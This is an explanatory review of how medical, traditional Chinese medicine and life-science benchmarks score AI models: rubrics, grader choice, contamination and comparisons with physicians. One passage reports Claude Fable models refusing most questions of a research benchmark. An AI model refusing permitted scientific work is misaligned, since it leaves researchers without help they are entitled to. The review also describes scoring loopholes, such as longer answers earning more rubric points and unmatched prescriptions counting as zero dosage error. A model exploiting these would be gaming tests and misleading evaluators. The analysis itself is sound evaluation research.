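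Many HealthBench conversations have several turns, but the model writes only one reply in each. It can earn points for asking a patient about other symptoms without ever having to use the answer.

OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, adjusts scores for length. Its 525 conversations come from physicians who were testing a chat assistant for clinicians. About a third are deliberate attempts to make a model fail. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that the hardest conversations are overrepresented by a factor of 3.5. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's ordinary answers are bad.

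Chinese benchmarks handle these problems differently. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses consultations from JD Health, an online platform that limits the length of doctors' replies, and includes a length limit in the criteria for each case. *ClinConsensus* (2026) addresses a different weakness. In HealthBench, an answer's good points can make up for bad omissions, so an answer about chest pain could score well without advising the patient to call an ambulance. *ClinConsensus* instead requires an answer to meet enough of the criteria together.

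### Scores from 2025 and 2026

Scores rose quickly at first. OpenAI reported 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for its reasoning model o3 on the full HealthBench. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, GPT-4o scored 0.0 and o3 scored 31.6. The scoring rule replaces a negative average with zero, so GPT-4o's penalties may have outweighed its points.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) from NAVER, a South Korean technology company, compares the company's medical model with models from 2026. The table shows results with reasoning switched on and no adjustment for length.

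| Model | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional | MedQA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KMed-31B | 51.5 | 59.2 | 94.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.3 | 69.2 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.1 | 66.5 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 29.2 | 52.9 | 95.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.8 | 42.0 | 94.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | 49.3 | 96.5 |

All six models score within about two points of each other on MedQA, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores on HealthBench Hard is 28 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on MedQA and the lowest on HealthBench Hard.

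NAVER made KMed-31B by training Gemma 4 31B further, partly on simulated consultations. These encouraged the model to ask for missing information and check the assumptions behind a question, and a language model then scored its replies against rubrics. Its score on HealthBench Hard more than doubled, while its scores on all four multiple-choice medical tests stayed within about 0.3 points of the original model's. HealthBench therefore seems to measure how a model answers as well as its medical knowledge. Asking for missing information is a good habit in a doctor too, but part of the gain could come from longer answers.

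These scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's because NAVER used a different model as the grader. In *MeditronFO* (2026), changing only the grader raised the HealthBench Hard score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, by 11.6 points.

The full HealthBench has become less useful for comparing models. *InclusionMed* tested eight models from 2026 on it, then dropped it because the models' scores were too similar.

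Scores on HealthBench Professional still differ between models and show which tasks are hardest for them. All ten leading models in *InclusionMed* scored highest on patient communication. Their median score was 69.1 on communication, 55.5 on clinical decisions, 48.8 on safety and ethics, and 47.0 on medical calculation. The older models tested in MedHELM had also done well at communication and badly at calculation, so the scoring rule probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

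### Models compared with doctors

On HealthBench Professional, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8. OpenAI built the benchmark, wrote the scoring rule and ran the comparison, so independent replication would be valuable. The physicians also had to write answers for a rubric, which isn't how they normally communicate.

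*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared models' diagnoses of real patients with those made by doctors. The 539 cases came from a large public hospital in Johannesburg and included scans, laboratory results and notes. Pairs of specialists agreed on a diagnosis for 300 of them. Using the specialists' diagnoses as the reference, three language models then scored the diagnoses made by ten models from 2025 and those recorded by the ward doctors.

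All ten models scored higher on average than the ward doctors on diagnosis and treatment safety. More than half of the 300 cases came from a group in which models and ward doctors disagreed most, but the result also held in the 139 cases chosen largely at random.

The models had an easier task than the doctors, however. They read a complete record after the patient had gone home, and the ward doctors had already taken the history and ordered the tests. Bassett and colleagues also left out patients who lacked an essential investigation, such as a chest X-ray for suspected pneumonia, but doctors in a crowded hospital still have to treat those patients. The Claude models gave a diagnosis in only about 65% of cases, because many records contained more images than those models accepted.

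### Doctors working with a model

A model's score doesn't measure how well a doctor would do with the model's help. OpenAI tested this for HealthBench by giving physicians model answers to edit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that in September 2024 the edited answers scored higher than the models' originals, and physicians working alone scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than the physicians. The benefit of a doctor's corrections evidently depends on the model, so a result from 2024 is weak evidence about current systems. HealthBench doesn't measure whether the doctor would have made a better decision, since it scores only the written reply.

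OpenAI also had physicians use ChatGPT for Clinicians in their daily work before its release. They tried 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to TechTarget. The product scored 59.0 on HealthBench Professional. These results are compatible because an answer can be safe and accurate but miss many of a rubric's points, and the benchmark contains far more difficult cases than ordinary work does. But physicians often ask a chatbot about things they don't know and may not notice mistakes in the answers, so the 99.6% is better evidence that they found the answers acceptable than that the answers were correct.

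## How is traditional medicine tested?

A practitioner of traditional Chinese medicine examines a patient by looking, listening and smelling, asking questions and touching, with special attention to the tongue and the pulse. The practitioner then identifies a syndrome, a pattern of signs such as "wind-cold invading the lung". This step is called syndrome differentiation, and two patients with the same disease can have different syndromes. The practitioner uses the syndrome to choose a treatment principle, such as dispersing the cold, and then a prescription, usually a mixture of herbs with a dose in grams for each. Much of the theory comes from old books in Classical Chinese, whose vocabulary and grammar differ greatly from those of modern Chinese.

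One case can have several acceptable answers. A patient may have more than one syndrome, and practitioners may disagree about which matters most. Practitioners who agree on the syndrome can still pick different herbs for the same purpose, or give the same herbs in different doses. Many syndromes also have several names. Most benchmarks still keep one reference answer per case, usually what the treating practitioner wrote.

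A score on these tests therefore measures agreement with a practitioner or a textbook, so a model could get full marks for reproducing a prescription that does nothing. Showing that a treatment works would require data on patients' outcomes, preferably from controlled trials, and none of the tests below scores those outcomes.

Other traditions get little coverage. Neither Bio-benchmark nor LingLanMedBench has any task on Ayurveda, the traditional medicine of India, or on Korean medicine, which shares much of its theory with the Chinese tradition. *KorMedMCQA-V* uses the Korean exam for doctors of modern medicine, and South Korea licenses practitioners of Korean medicine separately.

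### Bio-benchmark's four tasks

Bio-benchmark has three sets of questions about traditional Chinese medicine and one set of real cases, TCMSD. The table shows the average accuracy, in percent, of the six 2024 models it tested, with the lowest and highest scores in brackets.

| Task | Items | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMB-Exam | 200 | 54.4 (43.5–62.5) | 58.5 (45.5–68.5) |
| CMMLU-TCM | 185 | 73.5 (61.6–82.7) | 75.4 (57.8–83.8) |
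| MedLFQA-TCM | 200 | 72.3 (59.0–82.5) | 77.0 (61.5–90.0) |
| TCMSD, real cases | 200 | 31.7 (16.0–39.0) | 65.3 (59.0–69.3) |

In TCMSD, the model reads a patient's record and names the disease and the syndrome. Adding five solved examples to the prompt raised the average score from 31.7% to 65.3%, while the other three tasks gained only two to five points. The examples probably showed the models how the benchmark words its labels, since five cases can't teach a model much medicine. Jiang and colleagues instead explain that developers rarely train models with traditional medicine in mind, so prompts can make up for some of that gap.

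The 65.3% is also not the share of syndromes that the models got right. GPT-4o's 68.75% equals 137.5 items out of 200, so the scoring must give half points. If the disease and the syndrome are worth half a point each, a model that always named the right disease and never the right syndrome would score 50%.

### Licensing exams

Scores on China's licensing exam for traditional medicine practitioners have risen quickly. *TCMBench* (Yue, Wang et al., 2024) tested six models on 5,473 practice questions for the exam. GPT-4 did best with 59.9%, just under the pass mark of 60%. *TCM-Eval* (Cheng, Lu et al., 2025) tested more than 30 models on 6,099 questions, and Qwen3-235B answered 93.5% correctly. The two tests use different questions, but this can hardly explain a gap of more than 30 points. Models from Chinese developers did best on *TCM-Eval*. GPT-4o scored 74.2%, four points below Qwen3-14B,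 a much smaller model than Qwen3-235B.

TCM-Eval consists of official exams from ten years between 2003 and 2024, plus 600 new questions that practitioners wrote to check for contamination. Kimi K2 scored between 92% and 98% on every official exam but 79.7% on the new questions. Most of the other strong models scored a few points lower on the new questions. These don't seem to be harder in general, because GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better on them than on the whole test. Cheng and colleagues conclude that some models had seen the old exams in training. This is plausible for Kimi K2, but the drops of two or three points in other models could have other causes.

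The team's own model, ZMT-M1, scored highest, at about 96%. The team built it for this kind of test by training DeepSeek-R1 on 384,807 questions and answers from textbooks and mock exams.

The exam also includes questions that involve only modern medicine. One asks which test doctors most commonly use to confirm epidemic meningitis. DeepSeek-R1 chose a culture of the fluid around the brain and spinal cord, which it described as the gold standard. The answer key gives a smear from the spots on the patient's skin, because it is faster and more often positive. The model lost the point because of how the textbook interprets "most commonly used".

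### LingLanMedBench

LingLanMedBench goes well beyond exams. Its 25,620 items form 13 subtasks:

- 1,832 licensing exam questions (one subtask);
- 5,840 questions on basic knowledge (three);
- 5,948 questions on patent medicines, which are ready-made herbal products (three);
- 4,000 texts in which the model marks medical terms, half of them modern patient records and half classical works (two);
- 2,000 real cases for which the model writes the syndrome, treatment principle, herbs and doses (one);
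- 6,000 multiple-choice questions about the same cases (three).

Hua and colleagues tested 14 models, mostly from 2025, without giving them solved examples. The table shows the lowest and highest scores in percent. Scores for the writing task are based on the more tolerant of the suite's two matching rules.

| Subtask | Metric | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing exam | Accuracy | 48.3–95.5 |
| Basic knowledge, one right option | Accuracy | 65.4–86.1 |
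| Basic knowledge, several right options | Accuracy for the whole set | 24.8–64.8 |
| Basic knowledge, fill the gap | F1 on characters | 35.9–59.9 |
| Patent medicines, one right option | Accuracy | 37.6–74.3 |
| Patent medicines, several right options | Accuracy for the whole set | 18.5–48.0 |
| Patent medicines, fill the gap | F1 on characters | 49.9–74.4 |
| Terms in modern records | F1 | 35.2–71.7 |
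| Terms in classical texts | F1 | 39.0–62.1 |
| Cases: write the syndrome | F1 | 8.8–22.9 |
| Cases: write the treatment principle | F1 | 11.1–22.5 |
| Cases: write the herbs | F1 | 22.9–32.7 |
| Cases: choose the syndrome | Accuracy | 70.3–86.9 |
| Cases: choose the treatment principle | Accuracy | 68.2–80.4 |
| Cases: choose the prescription | Accuracy | 64.5–90.6 |

Scores on questions with several right options depend heavily on the metric. On basic knowledge, DeepSeek-R1 picked exactly the right set 64.8% of the time, but its F1 over the individual options was 91.0%. The F1 is higher partly because even ticking every option can score well, earning 75% when three of five options are right.

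Models that performed similarly on modern Chinese differed on classical Chinese. GPT-5 was the best of the 14 models at marking terms in modern records, with an F1 of 71.7, but scored only 47.5 on classical texts. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about the same on both, at 60.8 and 62.1. A term counts only if the model's wording matches the reference and the model assigns the right type. Large models often tidy the wording or add a symptom that the text only implies, and Hua and colleagues suggest that this is why some smaller models did better. For example, Qwen3-14B beat DeepSeek-V3.1 by six points on modern records.

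DeepSeek-R1 has the highest overall average, 51.1, but its average falls to 31.9 on a harder subset, which the team selected using the tested models' errors. The writing task has a large effect on the overall average because it supplies 20 of the 42 measures averaged. The average counts syndromes, treatment principles, herbs and doses once under each matching rule.

### When do two names match?

When a model writes the name of a syndrome, the scoring program has to decide whether it means the same as the reference. The strict rule accepts two names if one contains the other, so "ginseng" matches "ginseng root". This misses many synonyms, such as Yue and colleagues' example of "catching a cold from the chilly wind" and "external attack of wind cold".

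Under the tolerant rule, the program counts the characters that two names have in common, calculates an F1 from that count, and accepts the pair if the F1 is at least 0.7. It then pairs up the names to get as many matches as possible, using each name only once. DeepSeek-V3.1's F1 for syndromes rises from 11.9 to 22.9 under this rule. The best F1 for herbs stays at 32.7, presumably because herb names vary less.

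Names that share most of their characters can differ in meaning. Wind-cold invading the lung is 风寒犯肺, and wind-heat invading the lung is 风热犯肺. They share three of their four characters, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75, and the tolerant rule counts them as the same syndrome. Practitioners treat the first with warming herbs and the second with cooling ones. Hua and colleagues do not report checking how many of the extra matches are real synonyms, so some of the improvement may come from errors like this.

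### Writing a prescription and choosing one

Suppose the reference prescription has five herbs and the model writes six:

| Herb | Reference | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Codonopsis root | 15 g | 12 g |
| Poria | 15 g | 10 g |
| Licorice root | 6 g | 5 g |
| White atractylodes | 10 g | – |
| Tangerine peel | 6 g | – |
| Astragalus root | – | 20 g |
| Dried ginger | – | 6 g |
| Jujube | – | 10 g |

Three herbs match. Precision is 3/6 = 0.50, recall is 3/5 = 0.60, and the F1 is 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55. Astragalus counts as a mistake, although practitioners use both it and codonopsis to strengthen qi, the body's vital energy in this theory.

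On the 2,000 real cases, Qwen3-235B had the best F1 for herbs, 32.7. If the reference and the model's prescription each had 12 herbs, they would share about four. When models only had to choose the right prescription from five, GPT-5 had the best accuracy, 90.6%, though its F1 for herbs on the real cases was 32.0.

GPT-5's multiple-choice accuracy and its F1 are on different scales, so the gap between them doesn't mean it has about three times as much knowledge as it can write down. Guessing among five options scores 20% on average, while picking herbs at random from the 1,631 in these cases would score almost zero. F1 gives credit for each correct herb, while a multiple-choice answer is right or wrong for the whole case. The wrong options are prescriptions from other, loosely similar cases, so a model may only need to pick the one that roughly fits.

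The two scores also have different ceilings. A perfect model could reach 100% on the multiple-choice questions, but a skilled practitioner's sensible prescriptions would still differ from the reference on many herbs. Hua and colleagues didn't have practitioners do the task, so it is unclear whether an F1 of 32.7 is far below human performance or close to it. Prescribing the same dozen common herbs to everyone would give a useful lower baseline, which is probably well above zero because some herbs, such as licorice, appear in a large share of prescriptions.

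### A dosage error of zero

LingLanMedBench also measures the average dose error, in grams, over the herbs that match. In the example above, the errors are 3, 5 and 1 g, so the average is 3.0 g. If no herbs match, the scoring rule sets the error to zero, which is the best possible dosage score.

These zeros lower a model's average over all cases. Suppose a model matches some herbs in five of ten cases, with an error of 4 g in each, and matches nothing in the other five. Its reported error is 2 g, half that of a model that made the same 4 g error in all ten. A supplementary comparison of six models, most of them specialised in medicine, shows the effect. These are the results for four of them under the strict matching rule:

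| Model | F1 for herbs | Dosage error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 29.8 | 4.2 g |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat | 13.6 | 2.3 g |
| Lingdan-13B-TCPM | 0.2 | 0.1 g |
| TCMChat | 0.0 | 0.0 g |

TCMChat, a model trained for traditional Chinese medicine, has a perfect dosage score because it matched almost no herbs, and a case without a match counts as zero error. This rule probably also explains why GPT-OSS-120B's error fell from 4.4 g on all cases to 3.7 g on the harder subset, where it would have had more cases without a match.

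Hua and colleagues warn that these low errors don't mean the doses are accurate, and they leave dosage error out of the overall average. Their other measure, cosine similarity, is safer because it compares the proportions of all the doses, counting a missing herb as zero, so a prescription with no matching herbs scores 0. The example above scores about 0.51. The dosage error would be easier to interpret if it covered only the cases with at least one matching herb and were reported with the number of such cases.

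### Scoring the fit between syndrome and prescription

Scoring a model's choice of herbs against a single reference prescription gives good alternatives low scores. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this in *A benchmark dataset for evaluating Syndrome Differentiation and Treatment*. Their benchmark, TCM-BEST4SDT, has 300 clinical cases and 300 multiple-choice questions on basic knowledge, medical ethics and safety. For each case, it scores 14 aspects of the diagnosis and treatment, including whether any herbs are dangerous together or unsafe in pregnancy.

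To score the herbs and doses, the team trained a reward model, a language model that rates how well a prescription fits a syndrome. Each of its 10,000 training samples has one syndrome and six candidate prescriptions, which experts rated as good or poor matches. The reward model can therefore give a prescription a high score if it suits the syndrome, even if it shares few herbs with the doctor's.

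Li and colleagues don't report how often the reward model agrees with experts on prescriptions outside its training data. They built it from Qwen3-14B, which is also one of the 15 models they tested, so it may favour prescriptions similar to those Qwen3-14B writes. The training samples pair prescriptions with a syndrome rather than a whole patient, so the reward model may fail to penalise a herb that suits the syndrome but not the patient's other illnesses.

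The model chooses syndromes from ten options, several of which may be right. Its score is the number of right choices divided by the sum of right options and wrong choices. If three options are right and the model picks two of them and one wrong one, it scores 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.50. This format allows for patients with several syndromes, but the model no longer has to come up with the syndromes itself.

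Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above GPT-5. ShizhenGPT-32B, a specialised model, beat several general ones, but most other specialised models scored lower. Li and colleagues attribute this to their smaller size and to training that included few real clinical cases.

### Models and physicians on the same cases

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with people in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine*. They gave 60 cases, chosen from 349 real outpatient records, to 16 models available in September 2025. Sixty licensed physicians, with an average of 13.5 years of practice, answered six cases each, so every case had six human answers. Five senior practitioners then rated all the answers from 1 to 5 on nine aspects, including the syndrome, herbs, doses and advice, without knowing who or what had written them.

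DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.67 points above the physicians on average, and Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 each scored 0.63 points above them. DeepSeek-R1 beat the physicians' average in 58 of the 60 cases, and GPT-5 in 55. DeepSeek-R1 typically outscored five or six of the six physicians on a case, so a few poor answers don't explain the physicians' lower average.

Several features of the study favoured the models. Physicians could state which cases they preferred, but 11 of them were paediatricians and every patient was at least 26 years old. Another 18 specialised in acupuncture or tuina, a form of massage, and may prescribe herbs less often. The models led by the most on medical advice and on instructions for taking the medicine, where a long answer has an advantage over the short notes physicians usually write. The raters may also have recognised the models by their style, because ChatGPT added explanations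 in brackets and DeepSeek mixed English terms into its Chinese.

Highly rated models still made serious errors. Given a patient with a cough, Gemini 2.5 Pro added insomnia to the diagnosis and a sedative herb to the prescription. GPT-5 diagnosed a kidney patient with a heart rhythm disorder that the physicians' answers didn't mention. The leading models generally prescribed more herbs and higher total doses than the physicians, and some answers included pangolin scales, which come from an endangered animal. In the 37 cases where both the models and the physicians prescribed bupleurum root, the models' dose was 7.6 g higher on average.

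The physicians also agreed with one another less than the models did on syndromes and herbs. Any single prescription is therefore an unreliable standard, which partly explains the low F1 scores in LingLanMedBench.

Three of the four models specialised in Chinese medicine did far worse than the physicians. BianCang diagnosed the same lung disease in 42 of the 60 cases, including one in which the patient had kidney disease. HuatuoGPT-2 prescribed the same formula, Tianma Gouteng decoction, in 32 cases. On LingLanMedBench, a larger BianCang model showed a similar weakness. It scored higher than Qwen3-14B on the licensing exam (91.2% against 87.6%) but had a lower F1 for herbs (22.4 against 29.8). The fourth specialised model, BenCao, which the study team adapted from GPT-4o, outscored both GPT-4o and the physicians.

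Xie and colleagues also had seven junior physicians answer the cases, then revise their answers after reading DeepSeek's suggestions. Their ratings rose by 0.84 points on average, and all seven improved. No group revised its answers without DeepSeek, so some of the gain may come from a second look at the same cases.

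## How is open-ended research work in biology tested?

Biologists planning an experiment start from messy files and vague requests, and they can often defend several answers. Older benchmarks avoided both problems by asking short questions with one right answer. Newer ones give the model data files or a whole research problem and leave it to decide what matters, so the score depends heavily on how the test's builders tell a good answer from a bad one.

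### Laboratory questions with fixed answers

*BioEVAL* (Ye, Chandran Suja and colleagues, 2026) keeps the exam format but asks about research practice in bioengineering. Twenty-two research groups wrote its 380 multiple-choice questions, such as how to measure the pressure inside a growing tumour. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of 21 models, at 90%, and GPT-oss-20B, which can run on a consumer graphics card, reached 85%. Most models did worse on questions about experiments than on questions about principles. The suite also asks models to write the missing abstracts of 218 papers and to answer ten questions about experimental images. The best model got eight of the ten image questions right.

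Ye and colleagues mixed the 20 questions that were hardest for models with 20 that every model got right, and asked experts from other groups to review them all. The experts wanted to change or remove 16 of the hardest and five of the easiest, often because the wording was ambiguous or more than one option was defensible. The 90% figure excludes these 21 questions. The 340 questions that weren't reviewed this way probably contain more faults, since even a quarter of the easiest questions needed changes.

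Laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments, make it easier to define a correct answer. In *BioProBench*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2025) turned about 27,000 protocols into five tasks: answering questions, putting shuffled steps in order, spotting altered steps, writing protocols, and explaining the reasoning behind an answer. They tested models from 2024 and 2025 on roughly 1,000 items per task. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on the five-option questions, at 70.3%, and on ordering, where it restored the exact sequence 51.8% of the time.

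Exact match is a harsh way to score ordering, because an answer that swaps two neighbouring steps out of five scores zero. The benchmark therefore also uses Kendall's tau, which compares steps two at a time. Five steps form ten pairs, and the swap puts one pair in the wrong order and leaves nine right, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.81 over all its answers, so its wrong sequences must have had roughly 80% of their pairs in the right order.

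About half of the steps in the error-spotting task contain an error, so a program that always answers "error" has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. No model beat that F1 without a prompt asking for structured reasoning, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.64. With such a prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.69 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, scored 0.71.

Models were weakest at writing protocols. None reproduced more than 43% of the reference steps, but software judged the matches by comparing vectors that represent each step's meaning. This method would penalize a different protocol that works equally well and, as with the drug descriptions, could miss a wrong number.

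### Looking things up and designing DNA

LAB-Bench used multiple-choice questions and put the relevant figure or DNA sequence in the prompt. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) is a rebuilt version with 1,912 tasks, most of which need an open answer. Some require the model to find a fact in a patent, a clinical trial or one of 43 databases. Others ask which error in a protocol explains a failed experiment, or why experts excluded a study from a review. The models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro, had 26% to 46% lower accuracy than on LAB-Bench, depending on the model.

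Each of the 201 questions about figures and tables comes in three versions. The model gets an image of the figure or table in the first, the whole paper in the second, and nothing in the third, so it has to find the paper itself. Accuracy fell from each version to the next. Because the questions stay the same, the drop comes from locating the information rather than interpreting it. Web search helped a lot with finding facts in papers, patents and trials, but databases remained among the hardest sources even when models had tools.

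On 400 tasks with DNA and protein sequences, models that could open files did nearly as well with the sequence in a file as with it pasted into the prompt. On 14 tasks in molecular cloning, which means joining pieces of DNA into a carrier that cells can copy, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files. The sequences in these tasks are often more than 3,000 letters long. All models did very badly when they had to fetch the sequence themselves.

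A DNA design task can have many correct answers, so Laurent and colleagues test the designs with software. For PCR, a method that copies the stretch of DNA between two short primers, a program simulates the reaction with the model's primers and checks the product. For cloning, the model writes the whole plan in a simple formal language and a program runs it. A design passes if it works in the simulation, even if the benchmark's builders hadn't thought of it.

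### LifeSciBench

Programs can check some answers, such as a primer, but not judgements such as whether the evidence for a new drug justifies a trial in patients. LifeSciBench, the OpenAI benchmark from June 2026, scores these judgements with rubrics written by experts. Its tasks cover seven workflows, based on a survey of working scientists: handling evidence, analysis, design, scientific reasoning, validation and operations, translation (connecting laboratory findings to patients), and communication. They also span seven domains, from genomics and medicinal chemistry to clinical science.

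In one task, the model reads about mice that carry human versions of the brain's immune cells. Blocking a protein called PILRA reduced inflammation in the mice's brains, and the model must judge whether this is enough evidence to support an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. The rubric gives nine points for noticing that the experiment does not account for PILRA's role in restraining inflammation elsewhere in the body, and five for concluding that the evidence is insufficient. Other tasks come with microscope images, spreadsheets or raw sequencing data. Tasks take an average of four steps of reasoning or decision-making.

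The model may search the internet but gets only one reply, so it can't ask what a plan is for, as a human colleague could. The task writers deliberately left some requests open, partly to see whether models choose a suitable level of detail. A model therefore has to guess what the writer wants, and may lose points for a sensible reading that the writer didn't have in mind. To limit this, reviewers checked that every rubric rewarded only what the question asked for.

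Another 453 experts, who had not written any tasks, then rated them, and in more than 96% of ratings they agreed that the tasks were realistic, well grounded and useful. But these experts did not solve the tasks, and Liu and colleagues give no human scores, so it is unclear how many of the tasks a good scientist would pass under the same conditions.

Five models took the test. The table shows the average share of rubric points and the share of tasks passed, in percent.

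| Model | Average score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 57.6 | 36.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.9 | 25.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.5 | 23.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 20.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 39.9 | 13.0 |

On 171 of the 750 tasks (22.8%), no model passed in any attempt, and on a further 93 only one model passed. Many failed attempts still earned partial credit. GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI built for life-science research and offers only to approved organisations, earned at least half the points on average on 109 tasks but passed them in fewer than a fifth of its attempts.

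GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks but 28.1% of those that require files or links. GPT-5.5 passed 29.9% and 21.9%, so the specialised model led by 15 points on the first group and six on the second. Liu and colleagues conclude that the use of files is a major bottleneck. They are probably right, but the two groups contain different tasks, unlike the figure questions in LABBench2, and the tasks with files may also involve harder analysis. The difficulty of the analysis seems to matter, since GPT-Rosalind passed 57.7% of translation tasks but only about 30% of analysis and design tasks.

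Tasks that require an exact answer had some of the lowest pass rates. According to OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind passed 14.8% of tasks requiring a number, 24.0% of those requiring a sequence or molecular structure, and 27.3% of those requiring a DNA construct. The rates are low partly because a small error in calculation or format can lose most of the points.

The marking can also be too lenient. In a published example, the model plans how to join three pieces of DNA in a fixed order and is marked against a 100-point rubric. Each primer must include two particular letters so that neighbouring pieces end in matching overhangs. An answer with those letters wrong in one primer loses six points, so it could score 94 and pass easily even though two of the pieces would no longer fit together. The same plan would fail the simulated cloning in LABBench2.

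OpenAI built LifeSciBench, and three of the five models tested are its own, including the top scorer. The paper discloses this, and not all the results favor OpenAI, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score of the five on 214 tasks. The five include no Claude model. OpenAI also left Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 out of the newer results it published in September 2026 because they refuse most of the questions, so the comparison still lacks models from one of OpenAI's main competitors.

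Those newer results are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. GPT-6 Astra scored 60.3% on LifeSciBench and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59.9%. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these are average scores or pass rates. The gain over GPT-Rosalind's 57.6% is small if they are average scores, but very large if they are pass rates. A footnote also refers to a "Gold v1" version, which may contain different tasks. The safest conclusion is that the two newer models were nearly tied.

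### One right answer in messy data

Another approach uses data analysis, where the work is open-ended but the final answer is a number that a program can check. BixBench (Mitchener and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI agent research data and has it run code to answer questions about them. At its launch, the best model answered about 17% of the open questions correctly. By June 2026, Liu and colleagues described the benchmark as mostly saturated.

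Li and Ho (2026) argue in *GeneBench-Pro* that tests using real data can mark reasonable analyses as wrong. An analyst has to decide which samples to drop, how to correct for batch effects and which statistical model to use, and several choices may be defensible at each point. If an analysis has six such decisions, and a reasonable choice at each has a 10% chance of leading to an answer the test marks as wrong, a flawless analyst would pass only 0.9⁶ = 53% of the time. A long problem can look difficult for this reason alone.

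GeneBench-Pro uses data simulated by a known process, which makes it possible to check that reasonable choices lead to the accepted answer and that plausible mistakes lead to clearly different ones. It has 129 problems, mostly in genetics, each with three to 13 decision points. The agent gets data files, a short description and a question, and its answer counts as correct if it falls within a set tolerance.

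One problem concerns an inherited disease that a child can have only if both parents carry a faulty gene. One parent has tested negative, and the agent must estimate the remaining risk to a child. The parent still has a 4.0% chance of being a carrier, because the test misses some faults, and about 28% of possible partners are carriers, so the child's risk is 0.040 × 0.28 × 1/4 = 0.0028. The hard part is estimating the first two numbers, because the test's reliability varies with ancestry, some signals only resemble the faulty gene, and the partners who have been tested are not typical of the whole group.

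In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% with reasoning switched off. The best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 46% of the problems on every attempt. Li and Ho found that models often noticed a warning sign in the data but didn't change their analysis.

Li and Ho also work for OpenAI. They used GPT models to find weaknesses in the draft problems and make them harder, which could have put GPT models at a disadvantage, but those models still scored highest. External experts reviewed 82 of the problems, and the team corrected the ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers they found. The other 47 had no external review. Simulation is another limitation, because the data contain only the kinds of mess that the designers thought to include.

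In September, OpenAI reported 37.1% for GPT-6 Astra and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score had risen by almost four points since June, so a different setup or version of the test must explain part of the apparent progress. The September gap of about five points between the two models is a fairer measure of progress.

### From the test to the laboratory

None of these benchmarks involves physical laboratory work, and OpenAI warns that LifeSciBench scores don't measure a model's effect on research. As in medicine, the benefit also depends on the person using the model, who in biology has to carry out its advice by hand.

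The most direct evidence on this comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five practical tasks, including growing cells, that together resemble a workflow in virology. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned them to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. About 5% of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

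The trial had little power to detect a benefit on this measure because so few people in either group finished. The AI group's completion rate would have had to be nearly three times the other group's for the difference to be statistically significant. People with AI tended to do better on individual tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, a difference just short of significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial therefore rules out a very large benefit for novices from those models, but not a smaller, useful one.

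GPT-5 scored below 5% on the first version of GeneBench, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026), and newer models score several times as high on its harder successor. These gains are in data analysis, though, and may not help a beginner keep cells alive in the lab.

Trained scientists might gain more, particularly from data analysis. Reviewers estimated that a typical GeneBench-Pro problem would take an expert 20 to 40 hours, while a model's attempt costs several dollars. OpenAI argues that even partial automation would be valuable at that price. Its value depends on whether the scientist can recognise a wrong answer without repeating the analysis. GPT-6 Astra gets more than 60% of these problems wrong, and Li and Ho chose problems where plausible mistakes would lead to wrong answers.

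## How is free text scored, and can an AI judge be trusted to do it?

A program can mark a multiple-choice answer by comparing letters, but a free-text answer can be right in many different words. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to stop taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, before a dentist removes a tooth. For most patients, a clot is a greater danger than some extra bleeding, so the reference answer is:

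> Do not stop taking your warfarin before the extraction. Tell the dentist that you take it, and have your clotting checked beforehand.

The model replies:

> Stop taking your warfarin before the extraction. Tell the dentist that you take it.

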